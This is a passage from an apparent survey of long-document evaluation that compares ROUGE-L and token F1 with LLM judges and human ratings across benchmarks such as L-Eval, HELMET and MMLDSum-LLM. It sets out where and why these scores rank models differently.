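The summary figures are based on separate calls for recall, precision and fluency, plus one call per reference to extract the claims. Claim-by-claim grading therefore needs more calls than pairwise judging against one baseline. Comparing every pair of models needs far more calls, and their number grows roughly with the square of the number of models.

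Longer prompts also cost more, so both designs save money by leaving out the document. An and colleagues estimated in 2023 that judging with GPT-4 cost about $5 for the 96-question set and about $100 for four of their full datasets. They considered GPT-4 too expensive for all of their more than 1,000 open-ended questions.

Pairwise judging can pick up small differences. Two answers that both deserve a 3 on the correctness scale get the same score, but a judge that sees them side by side may notice that one is clearer. However, a win rate doesn't show how much better the answers are. A model gets 100% whether its answers are always slightly better than the baseline's or always far better. The claim-based score does change with the size of the difference. In the example with 20 claims, a thirteenth supported claim would raise F1 from 0.65 to 0.67.

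The designs also reward different things. A pairwise judge can weigh accuracy, completeness and clarity against each other, but the win rate doesn't show how it weighed them. Claim-based grading makes the weights explicit but leaves more out, so two coherent summaries with the same supported facts get the same score even if one is much better organised. That is reasonable for a user who wants to know how many important facts a summary contains, but a pairwise comparison comes closer to measuring which summary people would rather read.

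### Correct-or-incorrect judging in 2026

Many questions about long documents have short, factual answers, so a judge may only need to decide whether each answer is right. In *InfoMem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) train a small model to read long texts in chunks while keeping a compact memory. They use Kimi-K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, to mark answers on two of their four benchmarks, and string matching and F1 on the other two.

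Their judge receives the question, the acceptable reference answers and the output, but not the document or the name of the method that produced the output. It writes a brief reason and then a 1 or a 0. The prompt allows a 1 only if the output contains a complete reference answer with "exactly the same meaning" and adds nothing meaningful. If the judge is unsure, it must return 0. The model's score is the percentage of its outputs marked 1.

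This is stricter than Yen and colleagues' scale. The next table applies both sets of rules literally to a question about where some travellers are going, with the reference answer "the North Pole". A real judge might deviate from the rules. The first output is an example from Yen and colleagues' prompt, and the others are made up. The dog sled is a relevant detail that the reference omits.

| Output | Token F1 | Correctness, 0 to 3 | Strict equivalence, 0 or 1 |
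|---|---|---|---|
| They are headed for the North Pole | 0.50 | 3 | 1 |
| The North Pole, by dog sled | 0.57 | 3 | 0 |
| The North Pole. Polar bears eat seals. | 0.50 | 2 | 0 |
| The South Pole | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Token F1 barely distinguishes these answers, and it scores the wrong one as high as the first. The two judging rules grade the wrong answer the same way but disagree about the dog sled. A model that tends to add explanations could therefore do well under one prompt and badly under the other, even though its understanding is the same. Readers can't interpret the score if a paper says only that "an LLM judged correctness." The paper needs to print the prompt, as Han and colleagues do.

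Han and colleagues also had an undergraduate mark some of the same answers. The student and the judge agreed on 99.5% of answers for CorpusQA, which asks questions about collections of documents, and on 96.8% for LongMemEval, which asks about long chat histories. High agreement was easy to reach because most of the answers were wrong. The judge marked only 10% of the LongMemEval answers in this check as correct, so a judge that marked every answer wrong would have agreed with the student about 90% of the time.

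The remaining errors could matter in a close comparison. An agreement rate of 96.8% on 500 LongMemEval answers means 16 disagreements. On the same benchmark, Han and colleagues' method scored 12.8% and their main comparison method scored 10.0%, a difference of 14 answers. If the errors mostly favoured one method, they could account for much of that gap.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Engineering*, use a judge in training as well as in testing. They train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and the training program reinforces the behaviour behind the high-scoring ones. For most of the training data, the score is single-word recall, but DeepSeek-V3.2 judges the answers to two kinds of question. The first kind requires picking an item from a group, such as the player who was youngest when winning a first championship, and a model can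 get full word recall by listing every player. The second kind is mathematical, and word recall gives no credit for an equivalent form of the right number, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2.

When testing their models on LongBench's document questions and on FRAMES, another question-answering benchmark, Xu and colleagues report either exact match or accuracy according to an LLM judge, whichever is higher. Taking the higher score can reduce the effect of a judge rejecting correct answers, but not of a judge accepting wrong ones, so any remaining error is more likely to make the reported score too high than too low.

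## Long-document tests in which the two scores rank models differently

An overlap score and an LLM judge can disagree about a pair of models in two ways. In an inversion, both show a clear gap but rank different models higher. In the other case, only one shows a clear gap, and the other's ranking depends on a few tenths of a point. An inversion is worse for someone choosing a model because there is no sign of it in either score, whereas a gap of 0.3 points is visibly small.

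The early evidence comes from two benchmarks, L-Eval by An and colleagues (2023) and HELMET by Yen and colleagues (2024). The models tested on them are now several generations old, but studies from 2025 and 2026 report both disagreement and agreement between the two scores for newer models.

### L-Eval: the order at the top

An and colleagues report ROUGE-L scores and win rates judged by GPT-4 for 21 systems on 96 questions. Some of these systems are the same model run with different input limits or with a retrieval program, which finds relevant passages and gives the model only those. The table shows the eight systems with the highest win rates.

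| System | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge | Rank | ROUGE-L | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1.3-100k | 60.94 | 1 | 28.22 | 3 |
| GPT-4-32k | 54.16 | 2 | 36.18 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k (baseline) | 50.00 | 3 | 28.61 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-4k, embedding retrieval | 46.84 | 4 | 26.09 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-4k, keyword retrieval | 44.01 | 5 | 26.83 | 5 |
| Llama2-13b-chat | 42.44 | 6 | 24.07 | 8 |
| Llama2-7b-chat | 40.10 | 7 | 24.25 | 7 |
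| GPT-3.5-Turbo-4k | 39.83 | 8 | 26.90 | 4 |

On ROUGE-L, GPT-4-32k leads by more than seven points and Claude scores just below the baseline. The win rates from both judges, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, put Claude first. GPT-4 is very unlikely to have been favouring its own family here, since it rated a competitor's model above GPT-4-32k. But with only 96 questions, Claude's 6.8-point lead could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude only that GPT-4's win rates don't confirm GPT-4-32k's large lead on ROUGE-L.

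The two scores also differ on whether retrieval improves GPT-3.5-Turbo-4k. Both retrieval versions have higher win rates than the plain model, by four and seven points, but lower ROUGE-L scores. The ROUGE-L gaps are under one point, too small to separate the retrieval versions from the plain model.

The same eight systems rank highest on both scores, so both give the same order in all 104 comparisons between one of these systems and one of the other 13. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.72 for all 21 systems but only 0.43 for the top eight. ROUGE-L separated strong systems from weak ones in this test, but most people choosing a model want to know which of several strong ones is best.

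### L-Eval: four full datasets

An and colleagues also compared four models on four complete datasets. Two of them, QMSum and a collection of hotel reviews, require summaries. The other two require answers to questions. They are NarrativeQA and Natural Questions, which pairs questions from Google searches with Wikipedia articles. For the results below, each prompt included a length instruction, which told the model to write as many words as the reference answer has. Each cell gives the overlap score (ROUGE-L for summaries, token F1 for answers), followed by the model's win rate as judged by GPT-4.

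| Model | Hotel reviews | QMSum | Natural Questions | NarrativeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-100k | 18.6 / 61.4 | 18.1 / 58.9 | 57.8 / 51.0 | 19.1 / 57.8 |
| Llama2-13b-chat | 19.2 / 43.2 | 19.7 / 34.8 | 35.4 / 41.1 | 13.5 / 45.1 |
| ChatGLM2-32k | 16.6 / 17.1 | 20.8 / 33.8 | 37.9 / 33.7 | 14.0 / 34.5 |
| LongChat-7b-16k | 17.1 / 36.2 | 13.2 / 30.2 | 20.2 / 35.0 | 15.2 / 43.4 |

On QMSum, ChatGLM2-32k, a small open model, scores higher than Claude on ROUGE-L (20.83 to 18.13) but has a much lower win rate (33.75 to 58.89). A 25-point gap over 156 questions is too large to be due to chance, so the evidence for this reversal is much stronger than for the one at the top of the 96-question table. Length may explain part of the reversal, since Claude's summaries were still 22 words longer than the reference on average, and ChatGLM2-32k's were only 9 words longer.

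With the length instruction, Claude has the highest win rate on all four datasets, but it has the highest overlap score only on the two question-answering sets, not on the summary sets. Without the instruction, Claude still has the highest win rate on every dataset, while ChatGLM2-32k has the highest overlap score on every dataset. The instruction barely changes the total amount of disagreement, since the two scores rank 15 of the 24 model pairs in the same order without it and 16 with it.

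### Which score was closer to people

These comparisons alone can't show which score is right, so An and colleagues had three PhD students who worked on long-context models grade seven models' answers to 85 questions. The grades ran from 1 (totally unhelpful) to 5 (close to a human answer or better). Each model answered every question twice, once without a length instruction and once with it, and its average in each condition comes from 255 grades.

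| Model | People, no instruction | ROUGE-L, no instruction | People, with instruction | ROUGE-L, with instruction | GPT-4 win rate, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-100k | 3.08 | 19.59 | 4.04 | 31.57 | 60.88 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k | 3.00 | 25.96 | 3.58 | 32.93 | 50.00 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-4k | 2.89 | 24.88 | 3.30 | 30.75 | 42.05 |
| Llama2-13b-chat | 2.31 | 18.10 | 3.15 | 30.90 | 40.00 |
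| Llama2-7b-chat | 1.86 | 17.72 | 2.96 | 28.48 | 38.52 |
| Vicuna1.5-7b-16k | 1.84 | 17.90 | 2.21 | 19.40 | 23.23 |
| LongChat-7b-16k | 1.72 | 15.73 | 2.28 | 20.81 | 23.82 |

Counting how many of the 21 pairs each automatic score orders differently from people gives the following values of Kendall's tau:

| Score | Reversed pairs, no instruction | Tau | Reversed pairs, with instruction | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
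| Token F1 | 5 | 0.52 | 2 | 0.81 |
| ROUGE-L | 3 | 0.71 | 2 | 0.81 |
| Win rate, GPT-3.5 as judge | 2 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Win rate, GPT-4 as judge | 0, with one tie | 0.95 | 0 | 1.00 |

The text of the 2023 preprint states that length instructions raised ROUGE-L's tau from 0.5 to 0.8, but the grades and scores in its own table give a rise from 0.71 to 0.81. The 0.5 fits token F1, so the text may include that metric's value by mistake.

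It also states that all the automatic scores except GPT-4's "fail to correlate" with human judgement when the prompt has no length instruction. That is too strong for ROUGE-L, which reverses three pairs in people's ranking of the seven models. Only 1.5% of all possible orderings reverse three or fewer. F1 reverses five pairs, and 6.8% of orderings reverse five or fewer.

When the prompts give no length instructions, ROUGE-L ranks three pairs of models in the wrong order, and two of those pairs include Claude. People rank Claude first, but ROUGE-L ranks it below both GPT-3.5 models. The third pair is Llama2-7b-chat and Vicuna, whose average grades differ by 0.02. Without Claude, ROUGE-L's tau over the remaining six models would be 0.87.

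People saw little difference between the top three models in that condition, with averages from 2.89 to 3.08, but ROUGE-L wrongly put Claude more than five points behind. With length instructions, the ROUGE-L gap was smaller, but still favored GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k. This error was more serious because people clearly preferred Claude, giving it the top grade 120 times out of 255, compared with 73 for GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k.

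The GPT-4 judge's perfect tau is encouraging, but it comes from seven models, some of them far apart in quality. GPT-4-32k wasn't among them, so human evaluators never judged whether it or Claude deserved first place, the point on which the two scores differ most visibly.

### A reversal over nearly 2,000 questions

Li and colleagues found another reversal in 2023, when they tested models on a much larger sample of 1,951 short-answer questions about Wikipedia articles that averaged about 21,000 tokens. A version of GPT-4 limited to 8,000 tokens judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference. The same version was also one of the models tested, and it received only the beginning and end of longer articles.

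| System | ROUGE-L | Answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 8,000-token limit | 65.77 | 53.99% |
| GPT-4, 32,000-token limit | 60.75 | 71.52% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k | 60.66 | 66.82% |
| LlamaIndex (retrieval) | 57.08 | 59.61% |

The 8,000-token version of GPT-4 ranks first on ROUGE-L but fourth according to the judge, which was also GPT-4. Li and colleagues attribute the 32,000-token version's lower overlap scores to its longer outputs. The judge's ranking is also more plausible, since the 32,000-token version could read far more of each article.

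ROUGE-L and GPT-4's grades rank these four systems in the same order for summaries of scientific papers in the same benchmark. A ranking error on one task therefore doesn't mean ROUGE-L will fail on another, even with the same models and judge.

### HELMET: nine models at 128K tokens

Yen and colleagues reported both ROUGE-L and their claim-based score for nine models that summarized lawsuits from Multi-LexSum and novels from InfiniteBench, using prompts that included length instructions. The table gives the results for inputs of up to 128K tokens, the longest they tested. "Judged" is the claim-based score, on a scale of 0 to 100.

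| Model | Lawsuits, ROUGE-L | Lawsuits, judged | Novels, ROUGE-L | Novels, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.1 | 58.3 | 17.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | 23.8 | 53.5 | 17.0 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.8 | 44.0 | 14.5 | 29.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.6 | 43.9 | 17.7 | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7 | 38.8 | 17.3 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.3 | 39.7 | 16.4 | 12.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.0 | 15.1 | 16.4 | 3.1 |
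| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 21.2 | 15.9 | 12.4 | 2.5 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 15.6 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 0.2 |

On the novels, Llama-3.1-8B scores 17.3 on ROUGE-L and GPT-4o scores 17.0, while their judged scores are 15.3 and 32.9. The 8B model is nominally ahead on ROUGE-L, but the 0.3-point gap is so small that the metric effectively fails to separate the two models.

On the lawsuits, the two scores rank Llama-3.2-1B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in opposite order. Llama, which is small enough to run on a phone, leads 22.0 to 19.8 on ROUGE-L but trails 15.1 to 44.0 on the judged score. Llama also leads on ROUGE-L for the novels, 16.4 to 14.5, although its judged score there is close to zero.

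Tau between the two scores is about 0.5 on each dataset, so they order roughly three quarters of the pairs of models the same way. To see how serious the disagreements are, we can call a gap clear if it is at least one point on ROUGE-L or at least five points on the judged score. These thresholds are arbitrary, but they let us count all 36 pairs on each dataset.

| Result for a pair of models | Lawsuits | Novels |
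|---|---|---|
| Clear gap on both, same model ahead | 22 | 15 |
| Clear gap on both, different models ahead | 4 | 4 |
| Clear gap on the judged score only | 4 | 10 |
| No clear gap on the judged score | 6 | 7 |

ROUGE-L fails to separate two models more often than it inverts their order, mainly because six of the nine models have ROUGE-L scores within 1.3 points of each other on the novels. Seven of the eight inversions involve Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An earlier Claude model also accounted for most of ROUGE-L's ranking errors in L-Eval's human study. Leaving out the Claude models would have made ROUGE-L look considerably better.

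ROUGE-L does drop when a model breaks down completely. On lawsuits, Mistral-7B v0.3's ROUGE-L score falls from 23.2 at 32K tokens to 15.6 at 128K, and its judged score falls from 32.3 to 10.0.

People checked the judge's verdicts on single claims but not its ranking of models. Yen and colleagues' results for different input lengths offer a separate check. A model limited to 8K tokens receives roughly the first twentieth of a typical novel in the set, so it can't summarise most of the plot. With 128K tokens it receives most of the book. A useful score should therefore rise steeply between those lengths for a capable model.

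| Model, on novels | ROUGE-L at 8K | ROUGE-L at 128K | Judged at 8K | Judged at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.9 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9 | 17.0 | 17.2 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.2 | 14.5 | 14.1 | 29.2 |

The judged scores at least double, while ROUGE-L rises by 0.3 to 2.1 points. GPT-4o has a higher ROUGE-L after reading a twentieth of each novel than Claude has after reading most of it. This is good evidence that ROUGE-L misses large differences in content on this task, and it holds even if we don't trust the judge's preference for one model over another.

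### Newer models: separation and inversion

ROUGE-L still counts towards recent rankings. *LongBench Pro* (2026), a bilingual benchmark, combines it with a measure of semantic similarity to score summaries. It compares each summary with three references and uses the best match for each measure.

*CourtPressGER* (2025) tests models on turning German court rulings into press releases. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B scored similarly on the conventional automatic measures, but the LLM judge scored GPT-4o clearly higher. This looks like another case in which the conventional measures failed to separate two models. There is some reason to trust the judge here, because its scores for ten model configurations agreed closely with people's rankings. The reported tau has a magnitude of 0.82, which corresponds to 41 of 45 pairs in the same order.

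A more recent study found a reversal in the models' rankings between the two scores. In *MMLDSum-LLM*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models on summarising illustrated documents that average about 25,000 tokens. They also trained their own model from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The last stage of training rewarded the model partly for its ROUGE score against the reference summary. GPT-4o gave each summary an overall grade and, separately, compared its claims with those in the reference.

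| Model | ROUGE-L | GPT-4o's overall grade | Claim F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 0.30 | 4.83 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 | 4.79 | 0.85 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 0.34 | 4.77 | 0.77 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 0.29 | 4.75 | 0.73 |
| Step-1o-Vision-32k | 0.25 | 4.57 | 0.60 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.30 | 4.52 | 0.75 |
| The trained 8B model | 0.37 | 4.51 | 0.80 |

The 8B model has the highest ROUGE-L of all but the lowest overall grade of these seven. Of the 21 pairs of models, ROUGE-L and the grade rank eight in the same order and ten in the opposite order, and three are tied on ROUGE-L, so Kendall's tau is about −0.1. The 8B model and Claude 4 Sonnet have nearly the same grade, but a second judge, GPT-5, gave the 8B model 3.21 and Claude 3.58.

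Training a model to raise its ROUGE score gives it an advantage on ROUGE, so this case is weak evidence about models that weren't trained that way. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the references, so models that write like Gemini also tend to score higher on overlap. The claim F1 also comes from an LLM, but it ranks the 8B model second, behind GPT-5. A judge that checks content against the reference can therefore give a very different ranking from one that grades overall quality.

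The 8B model's final training raised both scores above those of a version trained only to imitate reference summaries. ROUGE-L rose from 0.28 to 0.37, and GPT-4o's grade rose from 4.29 to 4.51.

### Newer models: agreement and its limits

*MemoryCD* (2026) found that the two kinds of score agreed. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and summarised book reviews in the style of particular users, and each then graded all three models' texts against what the user had written. The judges tended to favour their own outputs, but their average grades ranked the models in the same order as ROUGE-L and BLEU-1, an overlap score based on precision. With only three models, this match could easily be due to chance, so the result is weak evidence on its own.

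Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, report token F1 and grades from GPT-5 for five recent models. The models answered 50 questions about scientific papers. In one condition they received the full text of 11 papers, and in two others a retrieval program selected three paragraphs. With the full text, both scores give the same ranking:

| Model, full text | Token F1 | GPT-5's grade, 0 to 1 |
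|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.537 | 0.650 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.493 | 0.610 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.462 | 0.600 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.378 | 0.530 |
| GPT-5 | 0.377 | 0.480 |

The study also asks whether a model does better with the full text or with retrieval, and there the scores often conflict. Banerjee and colleagues write that the judge preserves the order of the conditions under F1. Their own figures contradict this. Of the ten comparisons between the full text and a retrieval version, five come out in opposite directions, four agree and one is a tie on F1. Some of the gaps are tiny, but the result for GPT-5.5 shows how a reversal can arise even when the scores agree on every kind of question:

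| GPT-5.5 | F1, full text | F1, retrieval | Grade, full text | Grade, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 answerable questions | 0.471 | 0.402 | 0.671 | 0.500 |
| 12 unanswerable questions | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| All 50 questions | 0.378 | 0.386 | 0.530 | 0.460 |

On both the judge's score and F1, the full text does better on answerable questions and retrieval does better on the 12 unanswerable ones, where the correct response is to say that the papers don't contain the answer. But the full text's advantage on answerable questions is 0.171 on the judge's scale and only 0.069 on F1, so it outweighs the loss on unanswerable questions only with the judge's score. An overall ranking can therefore depend on how far apart a score places good and bad answers, as well as on which answers it rates higher.

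Fifty questions are too few for either total to show reliably whether GPT-5.5 works better with the full text. The inputs were also short for a long-context test, with a median length of about 32,000 characters, or roughly 8,000 tokens.

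## When word overlap misleads and when it does not

Apart from length, four features of an output can make its overlap score misleading. A good output scores too low if it paraphrases the reference answer, reports different facts that are equally worth reporting, or makes the point in more abstract terms. An output that repeats most of the reference's words but gets a fact wrong scores too high.

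### One reference, four outputs

The bridge example can illustrate all four. The reference is still "the council approved the bridge in march". Suppose the source document also gives the vote as nine to four, and the project needs no further approval.

| Output | Feature | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| councillors voted in march to build the crossing | Paraphrase | Yes | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
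| the council approved the bridge by nine votes to four | Different detail | Yes | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| the project can go ahead | Abstract phrasing | Yes | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| the council rejected the bridge in march | Wrong fact | No | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The false output shares six of its seven words with the reference, in the same order, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both 6/7, or 0.86. That is more than twice the correct paraphrase's ROUGE-1 score and more than three times its ROUGE-L score. "The council endorsed the bridge in march" would also score 0.86, because neither "endorsed" nor "rejected" matches "approved". Removing function words makes the problem worse, as ROUGE-1 falls to 0.75 for the false output and 0.22 for the paraphrase.

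A wrong word lowers the ROUGE score even less in a long text. If an output copied a GovReport summary of average length, 553 words, but changed one "approved" to "rejected", its ROUGE-1 score would still be 0.998.

An LLM judge that compares meanings should accept the paraphrase and reject the false statement. In both cases the two scores disagree, and the overlap score is wrong. The vote count is harder because a judge that checks every statement against the reference may also mark down this good output, in which case comparing the two scores doesn't reveal the problem. Even people might disagree about the abstract sentence, since it gives the upshot but leaves out who decided and when.

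### GPT-3 and the news

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) reported the first clear case of a prompted model whose summaries people liked but ROUGE scored poorly, in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 an article and a one-line instruction to summarise it, in three sentences for CNN articles and one for BBC articles. They compared it with two earlier systems, BRIO and T0. Separate versions of BRIO had been trained on the reference summaries of a CNN and Daily Mail collection and of a BBC collection. T0 follows instructions, as GPT-3 does, but its training data also included those two collections.

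The human study used 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from March to June 2022, recent enough that GPT-3 was unlikely to have seen them in training. Three people read the summaries of each article and picked the best and the worst, with ties allowed. They received no definition of quality, only advice to consider what they would like to see when browsing the web. The table gives the share of articles on which a majority picked each system, and its ROUGE-L score.

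| System | CNN, best | CNN, worst | CNN, ROUGE-L | BBC, best | BBC, worst | BBC, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 24.7 | 57% | 15% | 20.6 |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 31.4 | 20% | 56% | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 28.5 | 30% | 29% | 35.8 |

For BBC articles, ROUGE-L ranks the three systems in the reverse order of people's preferences. The scores and preferences come from different articles. The new articles that people judged had no reference summaries, so Goyal and colleagues computed ROUGE on 500 older articles from each standard collection. But the outlets and summary styles are the same, and the gaps are far too wide for the choice of articles to explain.

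Goyal and colleagues put GPT-3's deficit at about 7 ROUGE-L points on average. Against BRIO, their own results show deficits of 6.7 points on CNN, 11.1 on the Daily Mail and 20.4 on the BBC, so 7 is a low estimate for that comparison. Researchers already distrusted small gaps. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, estimated that ROUGE's correlation with human judgement is near zero for pairs of systems with the small score differences common in practice. The GPT-3 results show that even a gap of five points or more, which was supposed to be safe, can mislead when the systems learned to write in different ways.

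The preference for GPT-3 was strong on average, but all three people agreed in choosing it as best on fewer than 30% of the articles. BRIO's result on the BBC articles also needs some care, because about 30% of its summaries there were so poor that Goyal and colleagues replaced them with other BRIO outputs, some of which contained factual errors. On CNN, where they replaced no summaries, GPT-3 still led by 22 points.

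### Why GPT-3 scored so low

Departing from the article's wording can't be the main cause of GPT-3's lower ROUGE-L scores. On CNN, 41% of the word pairs in GPT-3's summaries did not occur in the article, against 36% for BRIO. On the BBC articles, the figures were 42% for GPT-3 and 61% for BRIO. GPT-3 stayed closer to the article's wording than BRIO did on the BBC collection, yet its ROUGE-L deficit there was three times as large as on CNN.

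The way the BBC collection was built offers a better explanation. It uses the first sentence of each article as the reference summary and gives models only the rest. A system trained on many such pairs learns how BBC opening sentences sound and what they usually contain. It may also learn to supply facts that the rest of the article doesn't mention, which raises overlap when the guess is right and makes the summary false when it is wrong. People who picked BRIO as the worst system often said they did so because its summaries contained misleading or incorrect information.

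T0's scores are a useful test of this explanation. T0 beat GPT-3 on ROUGE-L by 3.8 points on CNN, 5.9 on the Daily Mail and 15.2 on the BBC. On Newsroom, the only one of the four news collections that T0's developers had not used for training, GPT-3 was ahead by 0.8 points. T0's advantage therefore seems to come from having learned the references' style and not from summarising better.

GPT-3's summaries also differed from the references in content. Goyal and colleagues scored the summaries with QAEval, which uses questions to check how much of the reference's information a summary contains. On the BBC collection, GPT-3 got 0.119 and BRIO got 0.224. If GPT-3 had merely reworded the references, the gap should have been much smaller. BRIO also got higher BERTScore results on all three collections where the two were compared. BERTScore doesn't require exact matches, but that doesn't help if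 the reference is a poor model of what readers want.

The articles in these collections are short, averaging about 760 words for CNN and 430 for the BBC, with references averaging 46 and 23 words. The study therefore did not directly test long inputs, where the choice of content probably matters even more. Its great advantage is that people judged the summaries. An LLM judge's preference for GPT-3 would be weaker evidence, because such judges tend to favour machine-written text that departs from the reference.

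### Systems that imitate the reference

A workplace chatbot shows the same effect on questions with expert-written answers. *Towards Optimizing and Evaluating a Retrieval Augmented QA Chatbot using LLMs* (Afzal, Kowsik and colleagues, 2024) describes work with the software company SAP on a system that answers employees' questions about topics such as payslips and parental leave. The researchers trained LongT5, a small model with 296 million parameters, on about 86,000 of SAP's questions and answers. They gave GPT-4 only a prompt and the relevant policy article. An SAP expert then rated 100 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5.

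| Measure | LongT5, trained on company answers | GPT-4, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| BLEU | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Expert: relevance | 3.46 | 4.67 |
| Expert: truthfulness | 3.67 | 4.41 |
| Expert: usability | 2.59 | 4.11 |

LongT5 and GPT-4 get similar scores on the metrics based on single words and on the longest common subsequence. LongT5 scores clearly higher on ROUGE-2 and BLEU, which reward runs of consecutive words. A trained model can pick up the company's stock phrases, which produce many matching word pairs even when the answer is less useful to the employee. The expert also rated GPT-4 higher for readability, 4.76 to 4.02. Small differences in a single rater's scores are weak evidence, but a gap of 1.5 points in usability is hard to attribute to personal taste.

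The 8B model from Zhang, Yang and colleagues is a more extreme example because they trained it partly to increase its ROUGE score. In all these comparisons, one system had learned from references like those in the test and the other had not. A fine-tuned model is therefore likely to have a built-in advantage over a prompted one on overlap scores.

### Short answers: 0.142 against 0.723

With short answers there is less content to choose from, so wording and wrong facts account for more of the errors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) studies methods for detecting hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. Testing these methods requires knowing which answers are wrong, and many studies count an answer as wrong if its ROUGE-L score against the reference is below 0.3. The paper compared this rule with a judge, GPT-4o-mini, on 200 short answers from the open model Mistral-7B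 to questions from Google searches. Three people marked each answer independently.

Agreement with people was 0.142 for the ROUGE-L rule and 0.723 for the judge. These figures are evidently values of Cohen's kappa, because together with the published precision and recall they fit the following counts:

| Verdict | 70 answers that people marked wrong | 130 answers that people marked correct |
|---|---|---|
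| ROUGE-L rule: wrong | 67 | 100 |
| ROUGE-L rule: correct | 3 | 30 |
| Judge: wrong | 67 | 24 |
| Judge: correct | 3 | 106 |

Both methods caught 67 of the 70 wrong answers. The ROUGE-L rule performed poorly overall because it also rejected 100 of the 130 correct ones. In this sample, word overlap misled mainly by rejecting correct answers that were worded differently from the reference.

The sample greatly exaggerates how often this happens, because the researchers chose answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge conflicted to study how ROUGE fails. The counts imply that the two conflicted on between 76 and 130 of the 200 answers. Because of this selection, neither ROUGE-L's 0.142 nor the judge's 0.723 estimates agreement with people on ordinary answers, though the judge's score does show that it was usually right when the two conflicted.

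The study's examples match the causes in the bridge table. When asked for something a topographic map shows, a model answered "elevation", while the reference was "relief". The answer is acceptable, but its ROUGE-L score is zero. When asked how many episodes a television season had, a model answered "23 episodes", while the reference was "24 episodes". One of the two words matches, so the score is 0.5 and the rule accepts a wrong answer. The most common error was rejecting a correct answer because it appeared inside a longer sentence.

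### What happened on the full test sets

*The Illusion of Progress* also reports how many answers each method accepted on three complete test sets, each with more than 3,600 questions. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered without a document, and the prompt contained either five example questions with brief answers or no examples.

| Test set | Examples in prompt | Llama, ROUGE-L rule | Mistral, ROUGE-L rule | Llama, judge | Mistral, judge |
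|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | Five | 28.1% | 20.9% | 29.2% | 35.8% |
| NQ-Open | None | 24.2% | 7.8% | 43.2% | 39.0% |
| SQuAD | Five | 22.0% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 22.6% |
| SQuAD | None | 20.2% | 5.8% | 25.0% | 25.3% |
| TriviaQA | Five | 63.7% | 53.8% | 69.4% | 69.7% |
| TriviaQA | None | 58.8% | 29.0% | 71.1% | 64.8% |

The ROUGE-L rule puts Llama ahead in every row. The judge puts Mistral ahead by 6.6 points on NQ-Open and by 4.3 on SQuAD when the prompt contains examples, and the models are nearly tied in two other rows. With thousands of questions per test set, the two reversals are not due to chance. These answers weren't selected for conflicting scores, so they are better evidence about rankings than the 200-answer sample, although this comparison uses the judge in place of human raters.

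The examples in the prompt mostly changed the form of the answers. On NQ-Open, they raised Mistral's accuracy under the ROUGE-L rule from 7.8% to 20.9%, while its accuracy under the LLM judge fell from 39.0% to 35.8%. A researcher who relied on ROUGE-L would conclude that the examples had made the model much more knowledgeable.

ROUGE-L does far better on these answers without the fixed cut-off. If we randomly pick one answer that the judge marked correct and one that it marked wrong, both from the same model, ROUGE-L usually scores the correct one higher. Averaged over the test sets, this happens about 92% of the time for Llama and 88% for Mistral when the prompt contains examples, and about 88% and 83% when it doesn't. So for a single model, a higher overlap score is a fairly good sign that an answer is right. Overlap becomes misleading when the same cut-off is applied to two models that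 phrase correct answers differently.

### Short and long answers compared

Human ratings support the same distinction between short and long answers. Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024), in *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, compared ROUGE-L and GPT-4 with three human raters on 20 tasks. Some tasks required a word or a label, and others free text, such as a title or a rewritten question. The raters scored the correctness of each output from 1 to 3, and GPT-4 used the same scale with the reference answer in its prompt.

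The measure of agreement was pairwise accuracy, the share of output pairs that an automatic score ranks the same way people do. If people rated two outputs equally, the pair counted as correct when the automatic scores were nearly equal, which for ROUGE-L meant a difference of less than about 0.06.

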